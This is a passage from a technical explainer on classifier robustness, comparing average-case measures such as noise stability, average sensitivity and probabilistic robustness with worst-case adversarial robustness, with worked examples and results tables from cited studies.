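| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

Both columns of the table give upper bounds, so a smaller number is more informative. Noise stability gave the smaller bound every time, by a factor of between 2 and almost 10. The true values are unknown, so the table can't show how close either bound is to them.

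Neither noise stability nor average sensitivity shows by itself whether a model relies on a few tokens or on many, which is one of the problems Haris and colleagues raise. For example, a function that returns the first of its *n* inputs has a noise stability of ρ, and so does a function that adds up all *n* inputs and divides by √*n*, even though the first depends on a single input and the second depends equally on all of them.

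Average sensitivity also seems to have a natural continuous version, despite the objection that it has none. For Gaussian inputs, the average squared Jacobian norm weights each part of a function by its degree, just as average sensitivity weights each parity check by its size. This norm is also the rate at which noise stability starts to fall as ρ drops below 1, so it describes the effect of very faint noise, while noise stability covers noise of any strength.

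Noise stability has a serious drawback for evaluating image classifiers. Its theory requires the original input *X* to be Gaussian noise, whereas Novak and colleagues at least start from real images. One could instead add noise to entire photographs, but the formula with powers of ρ would no longer hold, and the noisy copies would still leave the data manifold.

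## How far apart can the average and the worst case be?

Average sensitivity averages over inputs and, at each input, counts every possible flip equally. An evaluator can replace the average with a search for the input where the classifier is most fragile, however unlikely that input is, or replace the count with a search for the most damaging change to a given input, even an ordinary one. People call both "the worst case", but a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

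### The worst input

The AND of ten bits has a maximum sensitivity of 10, because flipping any bit of the all-ones string changes the output. Each of the ten strings with a single 0 has sensitivity 1, since only flipping that 0 changes the output, and the other 1,013 strings have sensitivity 0. The average sensitivity over all 1,024 strings is therefore (10 + 10)/1,024, or about 0.02.

The gap between the average and the worst case can't be any wider for ten bits. If all ten flips change the output at some string, that string has a count of 10. Each of its ten neighbours has a count of at least 1, because undoing the flip changes the output back, so the counts over all strings add up to at least 20. On *n* bits, the average can be as low as 2*n*/2ⁿ when the maximum is *n*.

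The average also depends on the distribution. Suppose each bit records whether a safety check passed, all ten checks pass together half the time, and the other 1,023 strings share the remaining probability equally. The average sensitivity is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10/1,023, or about 5. The function and its maximum sensitivity haven't changed, but the fragile input is now the most common one.

MAJORITY on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8. Its maximum sensitivity is 51, or (*n* + 1)/2 for any odd *n*, because flipping any of the 51 winning bits in a 51 to 50 vote changes the result. About 16% of all strings are this close and the rest have a sensitivity of 0, so a small random sample would include some of the worst inputs. For AND under equal weighting, 100 random strings would miss the worst input nine times out of ten.

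### The worst perturbation of an ordinary input

When several bits are flipped, the effect depends heavily on who chooses them. This table gives the share of 101-bit strings whose MAJORITY vote changes when a given number of bits are flipped.

| Bits flipped | Chosen at random | Chosen to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 8% | 31% |
| 4 | 12% | 57% |
| 10 | 20% | 95% |

Random flips mostly cancel out, because about half of them add a vote to the winning side. Flips chosen to change the result all add votes to the losing side, and few random strings have a majority large enough to withstand ten of them.

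AND's output is much harder to change from a typical string. Making it return 1 requires flipping every 0, which takes about five flips on average, or half of all the bits. AND is more fragile than MAJORITY when measured by maximum sensitivity as a share of the bits (10 out of 10, compared with 51 out of 101), but far less fragile when measured by the share of bits an adversary must flip at a typical input.

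The same thing happens with real-valued inputs. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat. For example, such a classifier might have 10,000 input values and receive an input that lies 0.5 from the boundary, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every value.

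1. The squared length of the noise is about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, so its length is about 10.
2. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label. Gaussian noise of this kind has the same spread in every direction, so that part is a single Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. The noise changes the label only if this number exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations. The chance is about 3 in 10 million.
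4. Someone who knows the weights can move the input straight at the boundary, so a change only slightly longer than 0.5 is enough. If the weights are all the same size, this alters each value by only about 0.005.

The random change is 20 times as long as the chosen one and almost never works. The probability in step 3 doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the length in step 1 does. With 100 input values, the same noise would have a length of only about 1. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that, for linear classifiers in general, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to chosen perturbations by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

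Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap in trained networks in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They searched for an adversarial example for each image and, if they found one, also tried 2,000 random changes to the image, up to several times as long as the adversarial change. The table gives results on test images. For the first three collections, the networks distinguished two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

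| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with an adversarial example | 90% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Of these, changed by any random change up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not tested |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13% | 5.1% | not tested |
| Up to 10 times as long | 41% | 57% | 36% | 2.5% |

An evaluator who tried only random changes about as large as the adversarial ones would have found almost nothing wrong with these networks.

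Sutton and colleagues also prove a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε. If one draws a random change from a ball of radius δ in *n* dimensions, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(*n*/2)

For CIFAR-10, *n* is 3,072. With changes up to ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should change the predicted class of at most about 2 images in 10,000. They actually changed it for 41% of images. Either the networks' boundaries are far from flat at this scale, or the search often missed the nearest error and recorded too large a distance. The flat model explains why random testing is inefficient, but it overstates the inefficiency here.

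The margin, the distance between typical inputs and the boundary, is part of the explanation. Sutton and colleagues construct a case where the margin shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random changes then cause errors at a steady rate. A modest margin is enough to make random tests miss errors that an attacker can still find.

### What average sensitivity guarantees

Average sensitivity does limit the effect of random flips, as in the bound from Peters and colleagues. If every bit of a uniformly random string flips independently with probability *p*, the output changes with probability at most *p* times the average sensitivity. The proof processes the bits one at a time:

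1. Start with a random string. Go through positions 1 to *n* and flip each bit with probability *p*.
2. If the final output differs from the original, it must have changed during at least one of the *n* steps.
3. Before step *i*, some earlier bits may have flipped, but the string is still uniformly random, because random flips don't favour any string.
4. The chance that step *i* changes the output is therefore *p* times the influence of bit *i*, which is the chance that flipping bit *i* of a random string matters.
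5. The chance that any step changes the output is at most the sum of these chances. The influences add up to the average sensitivity, which gives the bound.

For MAJORITY on 101 bits and *p* = 1%, the bound is 8% and the true figure is about 5.4%. The bound is too high because later flips sometimes undo a change.

Step 3 requires uniformly distributed inputs. In the earlier example of three bits that always agree, MAJORITY has an average sensitivity of 0, but flipping two bits changes the vote. At a noise rate of *p* = 10%, the output changes 2.8% of the time, although the formula gives 0. Multiplying a measured average sensitivity by a noise rate therefore gives no guarantee for real data.

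Even for uniform inputs, the guarantee holds only on average. At the same 1% noise rate, the vote on a string split 51 to 50 changes about 27% of the time. The proof also assumes that the flips are independent of the string and of one another, so it doesn't cover flips chosen by an attacker or a fault that corrupts a run of neighbouring bits.

Average sensitivity gives a weaker guarantee against an attacker who can flip one bit. If some single flip can change the classifier's output on an input, that input has a sensitivity of at least 1, so the share of such inputs can't exceed the average sensitivity under any distribution of inputs. For AND on ten bits, with all inputs equally likely, the bound is 2% and the true share is 1.1%. For MAJORITY on 101 bits, the bound is 8, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who can flip many bits.

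### Why a few errors are close to almost everything

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) bounds the number of flips an attacker needs against any classifier of uniformly random bit strings. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of length *n*, then for large *n* at least half of all strings are within 1.17√*n* flips of an error, and 99% are within 2.34√*n*. For strings of any length, the corresponding limits are 1.52√*n* and 3.04√*n*.

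With 10,000 bits, √*n* is 100, so flipping 117 bits, just over 1% of them, is enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. With a million bits, flipping about 0.1% of them is enough.

The reason is geometric. Suppose we start with the set of strings on which the classifier errs and add every string one flip away, then every string two flips away, and so on. The more slowly this set grows, the harder the attacker's task. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the smallest possible boundary for a set of a given size, shows that the slowest-growing set is a Hamming ball, which consists of all strings within a certain number of flips of some centre.

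A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. About 1% of strings fall at least 2.33 standard deviations below that average, so a ball centred on the all-zeros string and containing 1% of strings consists of those with up to about 4,883 ones. Allowing up to 117 flips expands the ball to every string with up to 5,000 ones, which is half of all strings. Any other error set of the same size grows at least as fast.

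Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that isn't tiny. Most strings of 10,000 bits are within 117 flips of the error set, even though two random strings differ from each other in about 5,000 places.

Making the classifier more accurate helps little. By the formula of Diochnos and colleagues, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the number of flips only from about 1.17√*n* to 2.38√*n*. An error rate of exactly zero removes the problem because there are no errors to reach.

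This last point depends on what counts as an error. Diochnos and colleagues compare the classifier's output on the altered string with that string's true label. Many other researchers compare it with the classifier's original output or the original true label, and by either standard even a perfect classifier errs whenever a change alters the true label.

Whether we measure robustness by changes in a classifier's output or by its errors can matter a great deal. In one experiment, strings had 100 bits and the true rule was the AND of some of them. When the rule used 20 or more bits, the training data almost never included a string labelled 1, so the learning algorithm usually kept its starting guess, the AND of all 100 bits. Changing this classifier's output takes about 50 flips on average. But if the true rule uses 20 bits, setting just those bits to 1 makes the classifier wrong and takes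 about 10 flips, so counting changes in output would make it look five times as robust as it is.

The same geometry limits how well low average sensitivity can protect against chosen flips. If a function of 10,000 bits returns each of its two outputs for at least 1% of strings, the growth argument applies to the set of strings with each output. It shows that about 234 chosen flips can change the output for at least 98% of strings, however low the average sensitivity is.

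### Does this explain failures on images?

Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover images, which are nothing like uniformly random strings. Other theorems allow more varied distributions, but they still require each class to be spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, discuss one by Shafahi and colleagues for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, the share of that class which is misclassified or within distance ε of a change in label is at least

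1 − *U* e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

*U* is the highest probability density of the class. If the class covers the whole space evenly, *U* is 1 and the share at ε = 1 is 99.3%. Two random points in the space of CIFAR-10-sized images are about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison.

The theorem becomes useless even when a class is only loosely confined. Suppose each pixel stays within half of its range. The class then fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the space, so *U* is at least 2ⁿ. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the bound is below zero until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance between two random points.

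*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated how concentrated real image collections are. They searched for an error region that contains a given share of the images and that an attacker can reach from as few other images as possible. When the change to each pixel was limited, they grouped similar images into clusters, drew a box around each dense cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. When the total length of the change was limited, they built the region from balls around training images.

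The table compares these regions with networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

| Images and permitted change | Share in the error region | Share within reach of it | Trained network's ordinary error | Its error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by up to 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, total length up to 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
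| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The third and fifth columns are fairly close in the first row, as they would be in every row if concentration were the whole explanation. In the other two rows, the networks were much more vulnerable than the arrangement of the images requires. A better search could find a region with even fewer images in reach, which would widen the gap. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is "not the sole reason" for adversarial examples.

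The measurements don't show that anyone can build the more robust classifier, because the program selected the error region for its shape and there may be no practical way to train a network that errs only there. The estimates also come from limited samples of images, although the table's figures are for images that the program didn't use to construct the region.

In a 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, so that the number of pixels varied while the subject stayed the same. As resolution rose, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, which undermines the assumption behind most of the concentration theorems. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to construct, both for ordinary networks and for ones designed to be robust. Forcing the network to return a particular wrong label took only a little more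 distortion than causing an error of any kind, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether the cause is how geometry and data interact or how the networks are designed.

### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoid assumptions about the data distribution by adding the randomness themselves. They run the linear calculation backwards, using the error rate under Gaussian noise to predict the distance to the nearest error:

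distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(1%) is −2.33. If a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image wrong at σ = 0.1, there must be an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

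Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks fit this formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. Most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the linear prediction. The networks' adversarial examples are therefore about as near as one would expect from how often the networks fail in noise.

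The formula's prediction can be far off for a single image. A network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts this error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But the search also found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

For any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies are within −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error, and a flat boundary is the best possible case. This theorem again follows from an isoperimetric inequality, here for Gaussian noise. It doesn't guarantee an error near the original photograph, because it concerns only the surroundings of the noisy copies. Those copies lie off the data manifold, as most ordinary adversarial examples do.

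The formula suggests that average-case tests could estimate worst-case distances, but only with enormous samples. At σ = 0.1, a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5 gives an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. Someone testing 10,000 noisy copies would almost certainly see no errors, so they couldn't tell this boundary from one ten times as far away.

Noise tests are still useful as a quick check on supposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, and found that none improved accuracy in noise. However, a network can become more robust to small attacks without improving in noise, as one MNIST network did. Ford and colleagues also found that training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy.

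### Networks with random weights

Untrained networks show a similar gap between random and chosen changes. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, study very wide ReLU networks with random weights that classify strings of *n* bits. They prove that the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(*n*/(2π ln *n*)) flips away. Flipping random bits until the label changes takes a number of flips proportional to *n*, about *n*/3 in simulations. For 10,000 bits, the bound is about 13 chosen flips, while random flipping takes about 3,300. If every string instead had a random label, the averages would be one chosen flip and two random ones.

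The difference again comes from cancellation. One flip changes the network's score by at most about 2/√*n* of the score's typical size. Random flips push the score both up and down, so the combined effect of *h* flips is about 2√(*h*/*n*) of that size, and it takes about *n*/4 flips to match the score. Flips that all push the same way add up directly, so on the order of √*n* flips are enough. Picking the most influential bits reduces that number a little further.

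De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) extend this to real-valued inputs in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that, with high probability, the distance from an input to the boundary is at least about 1/√*n* of the input's length, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the upper limit from the concentration theorems, so random networks are about as robust as those theorems allow. An input can usually move much further in any direction fixed in advance, up to a constant fraction of its length, without changing label. Training on MNIST left the distances for real digits about the same, while training on CIFAR-10 cut distances to roughly a third.

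Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, gives a simple reason why a small change to an input can flip a random network's label. Daniely considers all rotations of a fixed input. If the network's first-layer weights are random, its score has the same distribution at every rotation. If its units also respond to opposite inputs with opposite outputs, the network gives a positive score to half of the rotations and a negative score to the other half. Rotations in many dimensions are concentrated, so nearly every one is close to both halves. The symmetry comes from the weights, so the argument holds for any data distribution.

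The size of the perturbation in this theorem depends on the number of values at each position of the input. An ordinary colour image has only three per pixel, too few for the theorem to be informative. The theorem is informative for a fully connected network, where the whole image counts as one position. The proof also doesn't show how to find the perturbation.

Random noise isn't always harmless, even to a typical input. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, study networks whose units output only −1 or +1. If two inputs to a layer differ in a share *v* of their bits, then with independent random weights each unit's outputs differ with probability

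(2/π) arctan √(*v*/(1 − *v*))

If two inputs to a wide network differ by 1%, the expected difference is about 6% after one layer, 16% after two, 26% after three and 34% after four. With a fixed number of layers, flips that are rare enough still seldom change the final output. If the number of layers grows with the length of the input, the network becomes so sensitive to noise that random flips are enough to make its output unpredictable.

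## What measures lie between the average and the worst case?

A worst-case test gives the same result whether a classifier gets most of the points near an input wrong or only a tiny fraction of them. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) compares two inputs that a classifier labels correctly. The classifier also labels 99% of the points near one input correctly, but only 1% of those near the other. Both inputs fail a worst-case test because both have adversarial examples.

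Probabilistic robustness tells them apart. For a classifier *f* and an input *x* with true label *y*, it is

PR(*x*) = the probability that *f*(*x* + δ) = *y*, where δ is a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution

This is 0.99 for one input and 0.01 for the other. Adversarial robustness at *x* is 1 if *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every permitted δ and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for both.

Researchers score a whole classifier by averaging either quantity over test inputs, so even a "worst-case" score is an average over the data distribution. The measures in this section differ in how they treat the perturbations around each input, and none involves searching for the worst input.

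Probabilistic robustness is similar to average sensitivity, but it counts wrong answers instead of changed ones. It also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the true label, so it can't detect excessive invariance.

### From the mean loss to the maximum

Suppose an image has only ten possible perturbations, all equally likely, and there are two labels. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. It is 0 when the classifier is certain and right, and with two labels any loss above 0.69 is an error. Here are ten invented losses:

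0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.5, 4.0

Two of the ten perturbations cause errors, so the probabilistic robustness is 80% and the adversarial robustness is 0. The losses themselves can be summarised in several ways:

| Summary | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0/10 | 0.70 |
| Mean of the worst 50% | (4.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/5 | 1.28 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | (4.0 + 1.5)/2 | 2.75 |
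| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.00 |

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from the study of investment portfolios, is the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. It equals the ordinary mean when the fraction is 100% and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks.

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a different scale, which uses powers:

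*q*-norm = (the mean of loss^*q*)^(1/*q*)

Raising the losses to a power gives the large ones more weight. For the ten losses above, the *q*-norm is 0.70 at *q* = 1, 1.37 at *q* = 2, 3.18 at *q* = 10 and 3.91 at *q* = 100. Rice and colleagues argue that the robustness people want from a classifier is probably somewhere between the average and the worst case. With Gaussian noise, for example, the maximum isn't meaningful, because the noise can be arbitrarily large.

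High values of *q* are difficult to estimate. Suppose one perturbation in a million has a loss of 10 and all the others have a loss of 0.1. At *q* = 10, the rare perturbation raises the norm to 2.5, but 1,000 random samples would almost certainly miss it and give 0.1. Rice and colleagues use a method called path sampling instead:

1. Start by drawing perturbations from the original distribution.
2. Gradually favour those with a high loss. At stage *t*, the chance of drawing a perturbation is proportional to its original probability times loss^*t*, and *t* rises steadily from 0 to *q*.
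3. Take the geometric mean of the losses of all the draws.

This works because the average log loss of the perturbations drawn at stage *t* equals the slope of log *z*(*t*), where *z*(*t*) is the mean of loss^*t* under the original distribution. Since *z*(0) = 1, log *z*(*t*) starts at 0, so averaging the log losses over all stages from 0 to *q* gives log *z*(*q*) divided by *q*, which is the logarithm of the *q*-norm.

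Where possible, the sampler follows the gradient of the loss to find damaging perturbations. Rice and colleagues found that this method gave much better estimates than random sampling. Each draw takes several gradient steps, so training a network on these estimates takes a lot of computation.

### Tolerating a small share of errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that it is hard to tell what a given value of *q* requires of a classifier. They instead set a tolerance ρ, and an input passes if at most that share of its perturbations cause errors. The classifier's score is the share of test inputs that pass. The image with ten losses passes at a tolerance of 20% and fails at 10%.

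A pass-or-fail score is hard to train on because slightly changing the network's parameters usually doesn't change the score. The equivalent for losses is a cut-off that the loss exceeds at most a fraction ρ of the time. For the ten losses and ρ = 20%, the cut-off is 0.5. It doesn't depend on how bad the worst losses are. If the largest loss were 8.0 instead of 4.0, the cut-off would still be 0.5, but the mean of the worst 20% would rise from 2.75 to 4.75.

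CVaR is never lower than the cut-off, so reducing it pushes down an upper limit on the cut-off. It is also much easier to minimise, because it has this form:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all α, of α + (the mean of max(loss − α, 0))/ρ

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, only the losses of 1.5 and 4.0 exceed α, by 1.0 and 3.5. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.45/0.2 = 2.75, as in the table. The training method of Robey and colleagues draws random perturbations of each image, adjusts α for that image, and then changes the network to reduce the losses above α.

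In many dimensions, even a small tolerance is far from the worst case, because random noise rarely points straight at the decision boundary. An input must be at least ε from a flat boundary to withstand every perturbation of length up to ε. A CIFAR-10 image needs only about 4% of that distance to withstand 99% of them, and less than 9% to withstand all but one in a million.

Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two classes of Gaussian data. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the extra error of the best linear classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions, whereas the extra error from requiring full adversarial robustness doesn't shrink. They present this as an advantage of probabilistic robustness, and it is one if the main concern is random noise. But the extra error is small because probabilistic robustness requires little more than ordinary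 accuracy.

### Which perturbations does the average cover?

Most studies of probabilistic robustness add independent noise to natural images. The original images come from the data distribution, but the noisy copies usually lie off the data manifold. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different but equally ordinary photograph.

The definition also allows other kinds of noise. The perturbation δ could come from a generative model that produces only realistic images, just as Hahn and colleagues draw replacement words from a language model. Probabilistic robustness would then use distribution-respecting perturbations. The evaluator has to choose a distribution that suits the application, and often nobody knows what that distribution is. For example, the noise from a camera sensor may be stronger in dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on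 how fast an object is moving.

In a proposal dating from November 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, deal with this by considering a whole set of possible distributions:

robustness at *x* = the lowest value of PR(*x*) under any distribution in the set

In the example with ten losses, equal probabilities give a probabilistic robustness of 80%. Suppose the true probabilities are unknown, but none is more than twice its original value of 10%. The least favourable distribution gives 20% to each of the two harmful perturbations, so the new measure is 60%. This measure is closely related to CVaR, because the mean of the worst half of the losses is the highest mean loss that any distribution within the same limit can produce.

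Wang and colleagues prove that their measure lies between adversarial robustness and the probabilistic robustness for any single distribution in the set. The measure is the lowest probabilistic robustness across the set, so no distribution in the set can give a lower value. It is at least as high as adversarial robustness because an input that withstands every permitted perturbation also withstands any random choice among them. The measure equals adversarial robustness if the set includes every distribution that always returns a single permitted perturbation. In that case, whenever an adversarial example exists, one of those distributions always returns it.

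To estimate the measure, a small network is trained to produce noise that makes the classifier err. The network sets the weights, centres and spreads of a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and can adapt them to each image. The program then enlarges noise drawn from this mixture to the image's dimensions and keeps its magnitude within the permitted limit. On three collections of photographs, the scores were lower than those for the standard noise distributions.

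A lower score is more cautious but not necessarily more realistic. The program looks for noise that harms the classifier, whether or not real cameras would record it, so the result is only as realistic as the set of permitted distributions. The search may also miss the most harmful distribution in that set, which would make the estimate too high, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed lower limit.

### Estimating robustness without thousands of samples

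The simplest way to estimate probabilistic robustness is to make many noisy copies of an image and count how often the classifier labels them correctly. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image for a stable estimate, so they derived formulas that need few copies or none. Their measure, which they call average-case robustness, is the chance that noise leaves the classifier's own prediction unchanged. An image that the classifier consistently gets wrong can therefore have a high score.

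With two labels, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the score of the other label.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. Its length is the fastest rate at which a change to the image can alter the margin.
3. Divide the margin by this length to estimate the distance to the decision boundary.
4. Divide that distance by σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel, and convert the result into a probability, as for a linear classifier.

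If the margin is 2, the gradient's length is 4 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, the boundary is about 0.5 away, or two standard deviations. The label then stays the same under the noise about 97.7% of the time. The Jacobian norm measures only the rate of change, so it is the same for a steep slope near the boundary and an equally steep one far away.

With more labels, there are several boundaries, and adding up the chances of crossing each one double-counts noise that crosses two of them. Suppose two boundaries are each one standard deviation away, so that noise crosses each one 15.9% of the time. If the boundaries are at right angles, the label stays the same 0.841² = 70.8% of the time, but if they coincide, it stays the same 84.1% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian distribution in several dimensions that accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

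This method is exact for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it assumes that the boundaries are nearly flat around the image. A second version averages the margins and gradients over a few noisy copies, which makes it more accurate when the noise is larger. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, sampling took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while the basic formula took 2 seconds and the second version took 6. Both formulas became less accurate as the noise grew, but they stayed more accurate for networks trained to be smooth.

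The formulas make it practical to compare individual images and classes. One CIFAR-10 network was much more stable on frogs than on aeroplanes. The least stable images tended to show an object similar in colour to its background. The probability the network assigned to its prediction was a poor substitute for these estimates. Estimating very small failure probabilities requires other methods, because the error from assuming a flat boundary can easily be larger than the probability itself.

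### Training against attacks and training on noise

Adversarial training searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image, then adjusts the network to label the altered image correctly. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the change to each pixel within a permitted limit. Training on noise uses a random perturbation instead.

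Robey and colleagues compared their CVaR method with both kinds of training on CIFAR-10, where each pixel could change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 of its range. Their network's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.8%, close to an ordinary network's 94.4%. At a tolerance of 1%, 88.6% of test images passed, compared with 82.9% for the best of the other methods. But under attack, its accuracy was only 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for PGD training. Training with a smaller ρ moved the method closer to the worst case, which improved accuracy under attack and lowered it on unaltered images.

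Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about random noise. They trained 229 models on seven datasets, using ten network architectures and 13 training methods, and found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns cover only images that the network labelled correctly before noise was added, and 0.03 and 0.12 are the largest changes to any pixel.

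| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a strong set of attacks | Still right with noise of 0.03 | Still right with noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

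KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output, regardless of the true label, and then trains on the true label as usual. AT-PR finds several adversarial examples for each image and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of errors.

The CVaR network did much better under a weaker attack, with 33.5% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, but that result alone would have been misleading. The network's training used 20 random perturbations per image, and the worst of 20 random draws is usually far less harmful than the perturbation a search would find.

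The two studies disagree mainly about which images to count. Robey and colleagues counted all test images, while Zhang and colleagues left out those the network already got wrong, arguing that being consistently wrong isn't robustness. But Robey and colleagues' score requires the network to predict the true label, so an image that stays wrong already counts as a failure. Leaving such images out favours networks with low accuracy, because they are tested only on the images that are easier for them.

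Multiplying the noise scores by the accuracy on unaltered images corrects for this. The result is the share of all noisy copies that the network gets right, leaving aside images it gets wrong without noise.

| Training | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 82.9% |
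| AT-PR | 86.1% | 82.4% |

At the noise level used in training, the network trained on uniform noise now comes first and the PGD-trained network comes last, behind even the ordinarily trained one. With noise four times as large, the adversarially trained networks are clearly ahead. Part of that lead depends on the type of noise used in training. A network trained on Gaussian noise correctly classified 79.6% of copies with uniform noise of 0.12, about the same as the PGD-trained network.

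The architecture matters too. For four of the five pretrained vision transformers in PRBench, training on uniform noise beats PGD training after the same correction, even at a noise level of 0.12. For the largest, ViT-Large, noise training reaches 89.1% and ordinary training 86.7%, both above the 85.6% for PGD training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise, since adversarial training already provides probabilistic robustness "for free". The corrected figures don't support this for modest noise, where adversarial training's loss of accuracy outweighs its gain in stability. Noise training is also faster. Each pass through the data took 3 seconds, the same as ordinary training, compared with 30 seconds for PGD, 61 for CVaR and 160 for AT-PR. It also generalised better, with a gap between training and test images of 4.8 percentage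 points under noise of 0.03, compared with 11.4 for PGD.

### Giving extreme examples less weight

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) tries to make adversarial training better suited to random noise. The method generates adversarial examples partly at random, favouring images that are close to the original and have a high loss. It then weights each example in proportion to e^(−β × loss), so those with the highest loss count for less.

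In theory, the right weights would exactly cancel the preference for high losses. The researchers prove that, with enough examples per image, training would then amount to training on Gaussian noise. But they draw only one example per image, and weights this strong would almost remove the difficult images from training. They therefore use a much smaller β, such as 0.001. An example with a loss of 10 then has only 1% less weight than one with a loss of 0, so the method remains close to ordinary adversarial training with a randomised attack.

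This table compares it with PGD training. The noise scores again appear to cover only correctly classified images, since many are higher than the accuracy.

| Images and network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Still right with noise of 0.1 | Still right with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
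| | Reweighted | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 76.5% | 46.5% | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| | Reweighted | 78.3% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 82.2% |
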